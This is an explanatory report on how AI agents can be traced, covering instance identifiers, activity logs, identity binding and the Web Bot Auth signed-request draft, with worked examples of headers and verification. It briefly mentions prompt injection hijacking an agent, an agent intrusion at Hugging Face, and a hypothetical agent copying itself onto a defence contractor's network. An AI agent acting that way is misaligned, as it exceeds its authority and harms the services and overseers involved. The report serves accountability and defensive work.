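# Agent identifiers and activity logs for tracing AI agents

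## What problem are agent identifiers and activity logs meant to solve?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending web requests or running code, with little human supervision. People use agents to buy groceries, book flights, watch prices and write software. Much of this work happens on services, meaning systems that belong to someone else, such as a shop's website, an airline's booking page or an API (an interface that a system offers to other programs). When an agent floods a service with requests, damages it or cheats one of its customers, the people who run the service can usually see what happened, but they usually can't tell which agent did it, who was running that agent or which AI model it used.

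Agent identifiers and activity logs are meant to provide evidence for tracing an AI agent's actions, which means linking each action to the people and software behind it. An agent identifier is a label that accompanies an agent's actions. It shows that an agent is involved and, in stronger forms, which one. An activity log is a stored record of an agent's inputs, outputs and actions.

### What a service can see

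*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes Operator, an agent released by OpenAI in January 2025 that types, clicks and scrolls in a web browser much as a person does. Unless such an agent identifies itself, its visits look like anybody else's. For each request, a web server can record the time, the page, an IP address and a user-agent string. Services with registered customers may also have an account name or an API key.

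The IP address identifies the network connection that the request came from. Anyone can look up which company holds it, and for an agent that is often a cloud provider that rents out computers. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft internet standard by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, explain that the cloud platform publishes the address as its own, the tenant publishes it as its agent's, and there is little to show that the tenant is the firm that actually rents the machine. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites and sells tools for managing bots, pointed out in May 2025 that several users, several products of one company or even several companies can share an address, and that addresses change when the infrastructure does. A firm can buy a dedicated block of addresses, but Meunier and Major call this expensive and slow, and a used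 block may come with its previous holder's bad reputation.

Even so, services rely on IP addresses. Nottingham (2026) reports in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, a discussion draft for the working group on bot authentication, that a site flooded with requests most often blocks by IP address. This also blocks everyone else using that address, indefinitely, and visitors blocked by mistake get no explanation.

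A web client identifies itself with a user-agent string. Cloudflare gives the example `Mozilla/5.0 Chrome/113.0.0 MyBotCrawler/1.1`, which would indicate a bot called MyBotCrawler working through the Chrome browser. But the client can put any text in the string. Nottingham notes that a scraper can copy the name of a respectable crawler, so a site that blocks that name also blocks the real crawler. The string can also fail to identify honest agents. Many of them control a real browser and send Chrome's string, partly because pages might not display properly otherwise.

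An API key is better evidence because it is a secret string that the service issues to a registered customer, and a stranger cannot guess it. The key identifies which account a request belongs to, but not whether a person, a simple script or an agent is using that account, or which model is involved. It is also not valid at any other service. An agent that works across the whole web would need a separate secret for every site, which Cloudflare dismisses as impractical, as do Meunier and Major.

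Accounts can also mislead, because an agent that logs in with its user's password appears in the service's records as the user. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for building governance rules into the architecture of agent systems, treats the distinction between a user and an agent acting for that user as basic, and says records must keep the two apart.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and found that most do not disclose by default, to users or to third parties, that they are AI. The reviewers read public documents and wrote to the companies but did not test the agents' behaviour, so they could have missed a marker that a company never documented. A website would struggle to use an undocumented marker anyway.

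### The chain behind an action

A full trace connects an action to an instance, a deployer, a user and a model. The instance is a single running copy of an AI system with its own user and history, roughly one session. The deployer is the organisation or person that runs the agent, and the user gives the agent its instructions. The trace continues from the model to a developer, meaning whoever trained the model or built other parts of the agent.

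Each link is useful for a different reason. The deployer can stop the agent. The instance's history shows what the agent was told to do and what it read while working, so an investigator can tell a bad instruction from a malfunction. The user may be the person to hold responsible. The model matters because other agents built on it may have the same fault.

An agent's developer, deployer and user can be different parties. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Microsoft, which deploys OpenAI's systems in its own products but did not develop GPT-4. But someone who downloads a model and runs an agent at home is both deployer and user. Knowing which model an agent uses may not narrow the search for its deployer much, since Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

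Suppose a traveller asks an online assistant for the best round trip to New York. The small travel company that runs the assistant pays a large developer for access to a model. It also rents browsers that run on a third company's machines, which agents sometimes use, according to Cloudflare's *The age of agents*. The assistant mistakenly reserves seats on forty flights and pays for none. The airline has a record of forty reservations, a cloud address and a Chrome user-agent string. The browser company knows which customer rented that browser at that minute. The travel company knows which session made the reservations and which traveller started it. The model's developer has the model's input and output text, filed under the travel company's account, but has no reason to look at it. Together, the four companies have all the records needed for a trace, but the airline doesn't know that the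 other three sets of records exist.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) centres on the split between what the affected party and the model's host can observe. The affected party sees only the agent's harmful actions, while the company that hosts the model sees only the model calls and the account behind them. Neither can link the actions to the account from its own records. The paper's cases include a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's API, and a romance scam in which one agent talks to hundreds of victims, each of whom sees only the invented persona.

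Human intruders also hide behind rented machines and false names, and investigators still find some of them by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. Chocron and colleagues accept that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people, and that existing methods are good enough for a single incident. They worry about the volume of incidents, because one deployer can run many agents at once, at machine speed, while each investigation across several companies needs separate permissions and faces its own delays.

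Their evidence for this is partly an analogy. Submissions to the public catalogue of software flaws rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the US standards agency NIST fell further behind even though it processed more of them. Processing reports of software flaws is different from tracing agent incidents, and these figures do not show how many agent incidents go untraced. A stronger reason to treat agents separately is that an agent can do harm that nobody intended. The travel company in the example has nothing to hide and would probably stop its assistant within minutes if the airline knew whom to call.

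### Signatures and logs

Anyone can copy a user-agent string, a problem that public-key signatures solve. The sender's software generates a pair of mathematically related keys. The sender keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. The software uses the private key and a message to compute a number, called the signature, and sends it with the message. The recipient then uses the message and the public key to check whether the signature is valid.

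A toy version of RSA, a long-established signature scheme, shows the principle. Let the public key be the pair of numbers 3 and 33, let the private key be 7, and let the message be the number 4. (Real software first condenses a message of any length into a number of fixed size.)

- To sign, the sender raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. The signature is 16.
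- To check, the recipient raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. The result is 4, which matches the message.

If someone changes the message to 5 in transit, the results no longer match. To sign 5 without the private key, a forger must find a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. Anybody can do that by trial and error. A typical real key uses a number of more than 600 digits instead of 33, and nobody has a practical way to forge a signature for it on today's computers.

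A valid check therefore proves that somebody who holds the private key signed exactly this message. The signer may not be the key's owner, because a thief who copies the key can also sign with it. An eavesdropper can record a signed message and send it again, unless the signature also covers something like an expiry time. The check also doesn't show who owns the key, so the recipient needs some other reason to believe that it belongs to a particular company, such as finding it on that company's website.

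Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard by which bots and agents sign their web requests. Meunier and Major, who wrote the draft specification, state that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. A missing signature also does not count against a visitor. Most web requests are unsigned, and a service learns nothing about the sender from an unsigned request.

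Signatures still improve on API keys in two ways. One public key works at every service, with no prior arrangement. Because only the sender has the private key, a signed message can also serve as evidence in a dispute. A message authenticated with a shared secret is weaker evidence, since the service could have produced it itself. Meunier and Major forbid signatures based on shared secrets in their protocol, partly for this reason.

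A log is a list of events, normally with one entry for each that gives the time and some details. The airline's log might have an entry for a seat reserved at 14:02:07 from a certain address. The travel company's log might show that the button marked "reserve" was pressed at 14:02:06 in session 8841, which a certain customer had started. Chocron and colleagues assume that a company hosting a model records the input, output, time, session and account for every call.

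To connect two logs, an investigator needs something that appears in both. Timestamps alone work poorly when thousands of sessions are running in the same second. Unlike a signature, an ordinary log also requires trust in whoever stores it, because they can delete or rewrite its entries.

### Whom to ask, and where to look

In 2024, Chan and colleagues grouped agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as measures for visibility, which they define as information about "where, why, how, and by whom" people use AI agents. Real-time monitoring checks an agent's behaviour as it happens, usually automatically, to flag or block harmful actions, much as a filter deletes an abusive text message on arrival. It can run without storing anything, which appeals to customers who worry about confidentiality but leaves no record for tracing an action afterwards. The paper surveys options and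 calls for more research before anyone puts them into force, mainly because records of what agents do can amount to records of what their users do.

Kolt, a legal scholar who co-wrote the paper, later made visibility one of three principles for governing agents, along with inclusivity and liability, and argued that it needs new legal as well as technical infrastructure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle of "traceable identity", which holds that it should be possible to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. Under this principle, model developers supply verifiable information about a model's origin and capabilities, agent developers build the systems that issue credentials, and deployers keep the credentials up to date.

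An identifier lets investigators trace an agent to its deployer, and the deployer's activity log helps establish what happened. Chan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a regulator receives reports that an agent is running financial scams. If the agent's transactions carry an identifier, the regulator can match it to a file on that agent and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. To investigate, the deployer has to search its activity log for the transactions, then find which instance of the agent made them, who was using it, and what instructions it was given.

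An investigation stalls if either the agent identifier or the activity logs are missing. Without logs, a deployer may learn that one of its agents was responsible but be unable to tell which session or user was involved. Without an identifier, investigators don't know which deployer to ask. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI. According to Chocron and colleagues, the attack was attributed only when the two companies' separate investigations connected.

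This division of labour benefits users because an identifier that every website can read need not contain the user's name. The deployer has the name and can release it to someone with good grounds for asking. Chan and colleagues suggest that investigators of a particular user should get identifiable records only if they show a compelling need or win the approval of an independent adjudicator. But tracing the user then depends on the deployer, who must have kept the log and must be willing, or legally bound, to share it.

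## What should an agent's identifier contain, and what makes it trustworthy?

The label on the assistant that reserved forty airline seats could have identified the travel company, the product or the session that went wrong. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes labelling the session, and compares this to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular Boeing 747 and can be used to find its maintenance and incident history.

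They call the whole package an ID. It consists of an identifier, a unique string that refers to one instance, and attributes, which are any information that could be useful to somebody dealing with that instance. They recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), from November 2025, still listed identifiers for instances among early-stage ideas and said it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale.

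### One identifier for each instance

The suggested form is `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. The first part identifies the system, which is a model together with the software that runs it, and is the same for every instance. The second part is unique to each instance. The travel assistant might have the identifier `travelbot-3:8841`, where 8841 is the session. An airline that received this identifier could block or report session 8841 while still serving the travel company's other customers.

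Copies of the same system can behave very differently. One user may give harmful instructions, an attacker may hijack another user's copy by planting text on a web page it reads (a prompt injection), and a third copy may malfunction. A label for the system could include only information that is true of every copy. Chan and colleagues therefore define an instance as a context window (the text a model works from when it produces its next output) plus the user who started it. One instance does not influence another unless they exchange messages or change something they share, such as a bank account.

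An instance in this sense is tied to a conversation rather than a machine. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, distinguishes the model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, and the workload, which is one process running on a particular host. One configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that one piece of hardware can also process requests from several instances together. So a cloud company's records of its machines can't replace instance identifiers.

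Users can save, split and merge conversations, so the deployer needs rules for when to issue a new identifier. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests these:

| Event | Identifier | Link |
|---|---|---|
| A user opens a new session | New instance identifier | None needed |
| A user reloads a saved session | Same as before | If the deployer issues a new one anyway, a link to the old |
| A user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions | A separate one for each branch | Both branches link to the original |
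| A user combines several instances into a composite | New one for the composite | Links to the parts |
| A user fine-tunes the model (trains it further on extra data) | New system identifier | Link to the original system |

These rules depend on which history matters for an instance's behaviour. A reloaded session keeps its history, so earlier incidents are still relevant to it. Two branches share a past but can't affect each other after they split, except through the outside world. A composite needs its own identifier because its parts may keep running separately.

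A deployer can apply these rules only to events it sees. If a user's own program sends a question to models at two deployers and merges the answers, neither deployer knows a composite exists.

### Which information, and for whom

Attributes can describe an instance's behaviour (such as past incidents), its properties (such as test results), its context (such as the instructions it started with) or its relationships to other instances. They can also be broad or narrow. An incident record might cover incidents involving one instance, anything one user has run, or one version of GPT-4 at a hospital.

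For a first version, Chan and colleagues suggest that deployers include or link to a system card, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of ancestor and descendant instances. A system card describes how a system works and how it performed in tests. An ancestor is an instance that created this one or whose history it continues, and a descendant is an instance that this one created or that continues its history. The ancestor and descendant IDs matter when one instance gives work to others. In an influence campaign, for example, one instance could start hundreds more and assign each one person to persuade. Each conversation might look harmless until someone sees that the instances all have the same ancestor.

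*Visibility into AI Agents* gives a longer list of possible contents, which it calls an agent card. The card would describe the underlying system, including results of tests for dangerous capabilities. It would also list the particular instance's tools and permissions, any set lifetime, the goal the user specified and the goal the agent appears to be pursuing. Finally, it would name the people and companies involved, including the user, the compute provider and any humans the agent has dealt with. This information would reveal a great deal about the user, and the paper says that fuller cards are more intrusive and should be reserved for riskier activities.

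*VET Your Agent* (2025) criticises earlier agent cards for describing capabilities without providing a way to check them. It proposes an identity document that includes the data needed to check them, such as the public key of a notary that can vouch for the model's outputs. The agent's identifier is a hash of the document, a short value computed from its contents, so any change to the document produces a different identifier. However, two sessions with identical documents would share an identifier, so an investigator would need another way to tell them apart.

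*Visibility into AI Agents* also sets out three choices in designing an identifier: which outputs carry it, who can see it and how specific it is.

Some outputs are easier to label than others. In an API request, the identifier can be an extra line in the header. In an image, it would have to be a watermark, which a determined user may be able to remove. Whether an output needs an identifier may also depend on its content. A purchase may need one whatever its size, while a request for computing power may need one only above some threshold. Labelling every output is probably impossible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* considers it likely infeasible to link individual mouse clicks to an agent, and asks whether it would be better to label groups of actions.

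An agent making a payment could show its identifier to the bank, to the person being paid, or to both. *IDs for AI Systems* separates primary parties, who receive the ID while dealing with the agent, from secondary parties such as auditors and regulators, who get it later from a primary party or from records. The deployer can also show different attributes to different recipients. It might disclose the user's identity only to the authorities, or disclose whether an agent's starting instructions contain a jailbreak (text meant to defeat a model's safety training) without disclosing the instructions. But the deployer has little control over what recipients pass on.

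An ID can also fail to reach the people dealing with the agent. If the travel company builds its assistant on another firm's model, that firm may issue an ID for the model's session, but the traveller and the airline deal only with the travel company. The travel company would have to link to that ID or copy its information into an ID of its own.

The least specific identifier shows only that some agent is involved. This is enough to warn a person that they are talking to a machine, but it is of little use to an investigator. *IDs for AI Systems* proposes a specific identifier for each instance, which leaves users with less privacy. If an instance keeps the same identifier for months, companies that compare records can follow it from site to site, as they do with web cookies, and learn much about its user.

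### Four conditions for trusting an ID

When the airline receives an ID along with a reservation, it needs reasons to believe that the ID describes the agent making the reservation. Chan and colleagues give four necessary conditions, where the author is whoever created the ID, such as the deployer:

1. The ID that arrived is the same as the one the author created.
2. The author it names is its real author.
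3. It belongs to the instance that the airline is dealing with.
4. The airline trusts the author.

In tampering, which violates condition 1, an attacker changes the ID on its way to the airline, for instance by removing a past incident. The proposed defence is TLS, the encryption protocol behind secure websites, which reveals changes made in transit. But TLS protects one connection at a time, so an intermediary that decrypts and forwards the message could still alter an unsigned ID.

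In ID spoofing, which violates condition 2, an attacker invents an ID and claims that a reputable deployer made it. Deployers can defend against this by signing their IDs, perhaps with a trusted third party confirming who owns the public key.

Signing the ID alone doesn't prevent instance spoofing, in which an attacker copies a genuine ID and attaches it to a different agent, because the copied signature is still valid. The attacker could then direct suspicion at an innocent user. The defence is to bind the ID to each output. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard that attaches verifiable statements about origin to images and other media. For the airline, the signature could cover both the reservation request and the ID, so that nobody could move the ID to another request.

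No such technique establishes condition 4, which *IDs for AI Systems* sets aside along with the accuracy of the attributes. An author can still sign false information through an honest mistake or carelessness. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* discusses this problem under certification, meaning checkable claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how it handles private data. It gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checking. An economist found in 2009 that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. The certificate attracted the sites that most needed to look respectable, and certificates for agents could have the same effect.

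### A scam call, step by step

Chan and colleagues use a hypothetical police investigation to show how the parts of an ID would work together.

1. A user tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates several sub-agents, possibly at different deployers, and directs each of them to call people through a telephone service.
2. Each sub-agent sends the telephone service its ID, which names its deployer and links to the original agent's ID.
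3. The service connects the calls. For each one it creates a call detail record, the usual entry that a phone company keeps, and adds the sub-agent's ID.
4. Some victims complain to the telephone company, which notifies the police.
5. The police examine the call records and IDs and contact the deployers of the sub-agents. They may need a warrant to see the deployers' logs.
6. By following the ancestor links, the police and the deployers find the original agent and its user.

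Suppose the original agent, `A:501`, runs at deployer A and has sub-agents `B:77` and `C:12` at deployers B and C. Two victims report calls that seem unrelated, and the logs at B and C each show one agent making calls. But both call records link to `A:501`, and deployer A can look up who started session 501.

The police could also ask internet providers who was using the IP addresses behind the calls, if the telephone company recorded those addresses. That takes extra time and effort and may require a warrant. Chan and colleagues concede that, on a conservative view, IDs could save time in this case but might not enable an investigation that was otherwise impossible.

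Even the time saving depends on the scammer's agents having IDs. A scammer could avoid IDs by choosing deployers that don't issue them or by running the agents at home, unless the telephone service refuses calls without an ID.

Linking IDs across deployers also needs more work. Deployer B can record `A:501` as an ancestor only if the original agent presents its ID when it starts the sub-agent and B's software can read it. The paper's detailed rules for linking cover events that a single deployer can observe. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that competing ID systems may fail to recognise each other's IDs, and that dominant companies may benefit from keeping the systems incompatible.

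IDs are more useful when an agent malfunctions, because nobody is trying to hide. In another of the paper's scenarios, an agent that gives its user recommendations starts spamming discussion forums and overloading other services. Each service could revoke the agent's API key, but the agent would continue elsewhere. If the agent has an ID, the deployer receives several complaints about the same instance, investigates, and can shut it down. A deployer could still ignore the complaints.

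### Binding an agent to a person or company

An identifier such as `A:501` leads to a session, but a court needs a person or a company. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* calls the process of making this connection identity binding. Someone first authenticates a legal identity, for example by checking a passport or a company registration, and then links it to an agent, an instance or a set of actions. The paper compares this to a licence plate, where anyone can read the number but finding the driver requires the registry.

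Binding therefore need not make the identity public, and could reveal only that a real person is responsible. The identity could also be attached to the agent's outputs as metadata or a watermark, but others could remove it, and it might reveal too much to strangers. Alternatively, a trusted intermediary could hold the identity and release it for good reason, much as an internet provider may share customer details in a criminal investigation. The paper leaves open who would run such a service for agents and who could require it to disclose an identity.

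Existing logins can link some agents' actions to a person. A bank already knows who its customer is, so it can attribute what an agent does in an account to that customer. But other services know only a pseudonym, and agents that deal directly with each other have no comparable login. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) finds a similar gap in recent systems for naming agents. These systems can show that an agent is valid and where to find it, but they don't cryptographically tie its actions to a person who is liable for them.

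More than one party may be responsible for harm an agent causes. If the agent belongs to an employee, for example, the manager who reviewed its actions and the company that employs them both may share responsibility. Binding can identify these parties, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* states that binding doesn't settle how to divide liability among them.

China has built a national version. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which users verify their identity once and then link each of their agents to it. The Ministry of Public Security knows who the user is but not which agents they have, while the State Information Center, another government body, knows which pseudonym each agent belongs to but not who is behind it. Websites and trading partners know neither. To identify the user, a legal authority has to compel both agencies to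 disclose what they know. Sub-agents that reach their tools through the same server as their parent inherit its link automatically, so users don't have to register each agent in a swarm of hundreds.

People at organisations behind the system wrote the paper before the launch planned for the third quarter of 2026, and it contains no data from use. They acknowledge that the separation is enforced by procedure, not mathematics, so a state that can compel both agencies can identify anyone. They also acknowledge that the system may point to a straw man, a real and verified person who lent their name but isn't responsible.

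In *How to Count AIs*, the legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think the law needs more than a link from an action to a human. They call that link "thin" identity and count *IDs for AI Systems* among the proposals that could supply it. They also want "thick" identity, which sorts AI agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the agents themselves when their owners can't control them. In their opening story, a user starts an agent from a phone app, and the agent makes seventeen copies of itself to improve the home internet connection. Together with agents from other companies, they end up using a defence contractor's network. Instance identifiers would distinguish at least eighteen agents there but wouldn't show whether they amount to one actor.

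They propose a new kind of corporation, owned by identifiable humans and run by AI agents, whose official acts all carry a digital certificate. Their case for thick identity depends on their prediction that the law will have to give agents incentives directly. Thin identity is enough to trace an action to a deployer and a user.

### Copied histories, wrong attributes and self-run agents

A user can break an ancestor link by pasting an old conversation into a new session instead of reloading the old one. The new instance has the same history and will probably behave similarly, but its ID has no link to the old one. A deployer could look for such cases by searching for similar text across a user's sessions, but Chan and colleagues regard this as invasive and perhaps suitable only where the stakes are high.

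Attributes can also be wrong without any attack. OpenAI released several new versions of GPT-4 but, as of April 2024, had not updated the system card since the first version. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests regular audits. *AgentDID* (2026) separates lasting attributes, such as the model and its tools, from changing conditions, such as the agent's current workload. An outside issuer certifies the lasting attributes in advance, and the other party challenges the agent to prove the changing conditions when they interact. This helps with information that goes out of date within hours, but it would not correct an issuer's mistake about the model.

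The largest gap concerns people who run agents on their own or rented computers, because they have no separate deployer to issue an ID or keep a log. If services begin to require IDs, these users could be shut out or forced to hand their agents over to a commercial deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* and *Visibility into AI Agents* both suggest Let's Encrypt as a model. This non-profit gives websites the certificates they need for secure connections, free and automatically, and it helped make such connections normal. A similar service could issue IDs on request, working with the software that people use to run agents. Chan and colleagues leave the practical details to future work.

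Those details matter because Let's Encrypt has an easier task. It certifies that an applicant controls a web address, which a computer can test. An automated issuer of agent IDs has no equally simple way to check which model someone is running at home, what the agent did yesterday or which agent created it, so it would have to take the user's word. It could give an honest hobbyist an ID that services recognise across visits, but unless it also verified who was asking, a scammer could request a new ID for every call.

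## How does a signed web request show which deployer sent it?

Web Bot Auth, like Let's Encrypt, tests whether someone controls a web address. A deployer publishes a public key at an address on its own website. Its agent signs requests with the matching private key and includes that address in each one. The receiving site fetches the public key from the address and uses it to check the signature.

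On 1 September 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted the specification by Meunier and Major as its own draft. Details can still change before it becomes a standard.

### Publishing the key

Suppose the travel company whose assistant reserved forty seats owns the domain `travelbot.example`. It generates a key pair and puts the public key in a file called a key directory, at this address:

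`https://travelbot.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`

The part after the domain is the same for every deployer. Web standards reserve addresses that begin with `/.well-known/` for files of this kind, so whoever runs the domain stands behind what appears there. The file might contain the following:

```
{"keys": [{
  "kty": "OKP",
  "crv": "Ed25519",
  "kid": "poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U",
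  "x": "JrQLj5P_89iXES9-vFgrIy29clF9CC_oPPsw3c5D0bs",
  "nbf": 1790812800,
  "exp": 1793404800
}]}
```

The value `x` is the public key. `kty` and `crv` give its type, here Ed25519, a signature scheme that does the same job as RSA with much shorter keys. `kid` is a hash of the key, which anyone can recompute. `nbf` ("not before") and `exp` set the period in which the key is valid, counted in seconds since the start of 1970. This key is valid from 1 to 31 October 2026. (It is a public test key from the draft's examples, so no real deployer should use it.)

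### The three headers

On the afternoon of 1 October, the assistant reserves a seat. Its request looks like this, with one long line wrapped and the signature shortened:

```
POST /reservations HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://travelbot.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
  created=1790863326;expires=1790863626;
  keyid="poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U";
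  tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:hW9k...3Bg==:

flight=204&seats=1
```

The first line gives the method and the path on the site. The method here is `POST`, which submits something, while `GET` only fetches a page. `Host` is the site's name, and the last line is the body, which holds the order.

Web Bot Auth adds three headers to a request. `Signature-Agent` gives the website where the deployer publishes its keys. `Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers and the signature's parameters. `Signature` contains the signature itself, encoded as text. A request can carry several signatures, so a label such as `sig1` shows which entries belong to the same signature.

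`Signature-Input` has five required fields:

| Field | Value here | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Covered components | `"@authority"` and `"signature-agent";key="sig1"` | The parts of the request that the signature protects, in this case the site's name and the address in `Signature-Agent` |
| `created` | 14:02:06 UTC, 1 October 2026 | When the agent signed |
| `expires` | 14:07:06 UTC, the same day | When the signature stops being valid |
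| `keyid` | `poqkLGiy...` | Which key in the directory to use |
| `tag` | `web-bot-auth` | Separates these signatures from other uses of the same signing method |

An agent may also add a nonce, which is a random value meant to be used only once.

### What the signature protects

The agent doesn't sign the whole request. Its software assembles a short text with one line for each covered component and a final line for the other fields. For this request, the text is:

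```
"@authority": airline.example
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://travelbot.example"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
  created=1790863326;expires=1790863626;
  keyid="poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U";
  tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The final line is a single line, wrapped here. The software signs this text with the private key. The airline's server builds the same text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. The check fails if even one character of the text differs, but it doesn't detect changes to parts of the request outside the text.

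| Change to the request | Does the signature still pass? |
|---|---|
| Sending it to `hotel.example` | No |
| Naming a different website in `Signature-Agent` | No |
| Moving the expiry from 14:07 to 18:00 | No |
| Renaming `sig1` in the `Signature-Agent` header | No, because the signed text contains that label |
| Changing `/reservations` to `/cancellations` | Yes |
| Changing `POST` to `GET` | Yes |
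| Changing `seats=1` to `seats=40` | Yes |
| Changing the user-agent string, or sending it from another IP address | Yes |

This minimal signature meets the draft's requirements, but anyone who copies it can attach it to any other request to the airline until 14:07. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, so a deployer could follow their advice and still leave such a signature usable for most of a day.

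An agent can protect more by covering more. Adding `"@method"`, `"@path"` and `"content-digest"` to the list would put these lines into the signed text:

```
"@method": POST
"@path": /reservations
"content-digest": sha-256=:(hash of the body):
```

The `Content-Digest` header contains a hash of the body. If someone changes the order to forty seats, the hash no longer matches the body, and if they also replace the hash, the signature fails. The agent can also sign the full address, including any search terms after the path, but then the signature fails if a server along the way reorders those terms.

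Meunier and Major leave all this optional, partly because most automated traffic only fetches pages and has no body to protect. Hashing would also force agents to hold a whole body in memory before sending it. That default is reasonable for a crawler that indexes news articles but poor for an agent that spends money, because a minimal signature is weak evidence in a dispute. If the travel company denied ordering forty seats, the airline could show only that someone with the company's key had signed a request to the airline that afternoon, because the airline could have attached that signature to a different order itself.

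### How a site checks a request

The airline's server reads the three headers and checks whether it already has a key from `travelbot.example` with the right `keyid`. If not, it fetches the key directory and keeps a copy, which makes later requests faster. The server then rebuilds the signed text, checks the signature against it and makes sure the signature has not expired.

The server must store each key together with the address it came from. If it stored keys by `keyid` alone, an attacker could publish a key at `attacker.example` and send a request that correctly names that address, and the airline's server would store the key. The attacker could then use the same key to sign a request that names `travelbot.example`. The server would find the stored key, accept the signature and attribute the request to the travel company. The company could not notice, because the server never fetched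 its directory.

If the deployer's directory is offline and the server has no saved copy, the server can't verify the request, but it has no reason to think the signature is false either. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat this "unverified" outcome as one signal among others. If the directory responds but doesn't list the key, they count that as evidence that the deployer withdrew it, but they don't draw the same conclusion from a failed connection. After a failed connection, the server should keep any saved copy, since otherwise a brief outage at one deployer would invalidate its keys everywhere.

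Fetching the directory is risky because the sender chooses the address. A hostile client could name a machine on the airline's internal network and make the server contact it. The draft therefore recommends blocking internal addresses and limiting the time and size of each fetch.

A site can also leave signature checking to a proxy, a server that receives traffic on the site's behalf. If the proxy changes the site's name or another signed part of the request before forwarding it, the site can no longer check the signature itself and has to rely on the proxy's result.

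### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at the named address signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't show who the deployer is, what the agent is for or whether it has authority to act.

Identifying the deployer from the address takes ordinary investigation. By fetching the directory over an encrypted connection, the airline confirms that `travelbot.example` was serving this key at that moment. It can then look for a contact on the company's website, or go to court to learn who registered the domain. This works well for a company that wants people to find it, but a fraudster can register `travelb0t.example`, publish a key there and produce valid signatures, then abandon the domain after the first complaint. The protocol isn't designed to prevent this. Meunier and Major write that it is meant for honest clients that want sites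 to recognise them.

The address is also less informative if the agent names a key file outside the reserved `/.well-known/` location, which the draft allows anywhere on a website. The encrypted connection confirms which website served the file, but not who controls that part of the site. On a shared hosting service, the file could belong to any customer.

The signer may also not be the deployer the airline is looking for. The travel assistant works through a rented browser on another company's machines, and the browser company may sign the requests. The airline would then learn the browser company's address and have to ask it which customer was using that browser.

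Two signatures on the same request can preserve more of this chain. In the draft's example, Alice's agent signs a request and passes it to a remote browser, which adds its own signature covering the agent's as well. The site checks each signature separately. Together they show that the browser forwarded a request signed by Alice's agent. Showing that the agent authorised the browser to act for it would need a separate credential.

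The signature also doesn't identify which instance of an agent sent the request. Meunier and Major advise deployers to give each agent its own key and directory, so a site can tell a company's travel assistant from its price monitor. But every session of the travel assistant can use the same key, so the airline wouldn't learn that session 8841 made the reservations. The draft allows an agent to sign extra headers, one of which could carry a session number, but it doesn't define a header for that.

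### Copied signatures and stolen keys

A signature that covers the whole request doesn't prevent a replay, in which someone records the signed request and sends it again. A person who captures a fully signed order for one seat can send it forty times before 14:07, and every copy will pass the signature check. Encryption hides the request from strangers on the network, but the site's proxy can see it, and so can anyone who obtains logs that include the headers.

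A nonce helps if the airline records each one and rejects repeats. All its servers must share that record, or an attacker could send the copy to a server that has no record of the original. The server has to keep each nonce until the signature expires, so longer expiry times mean storing more nonces. Meunier and Major let each site decide whether to require nonces. A site that requires one can refuse a request and ask the agent to sign again with a nonce.

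Patton (2025), of Cloudflare, told the IETF's HTTP group that he and a colleague feared the mechanism "may be insufficient". For stronger protection, he proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it. A copied signature would then fail on any other connection, but so would a signature that passed through a proxy, because the proxy opens a new connection to the site. The September draft does not tie signatures to connections. It works entirely within the web request so that signatures remain valid after passing through intermediaries.

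Deployers can reduce the damage from key theft by replacing keys regularly, which is called rotation. The travel company adds a new key to its directory and removes the old one after it expires. Sites still recognise the agent because they identify it by the address, not the key.

Key rotation can make old signatures hard to check. If the airline examines an October request the following spring, the key will probably no longer be in the directory, and the airline will need a saved copy of it to check the signature. The travel company could dispute a copy that only the airline had kept, so a copy held by a third party would be better evidence.

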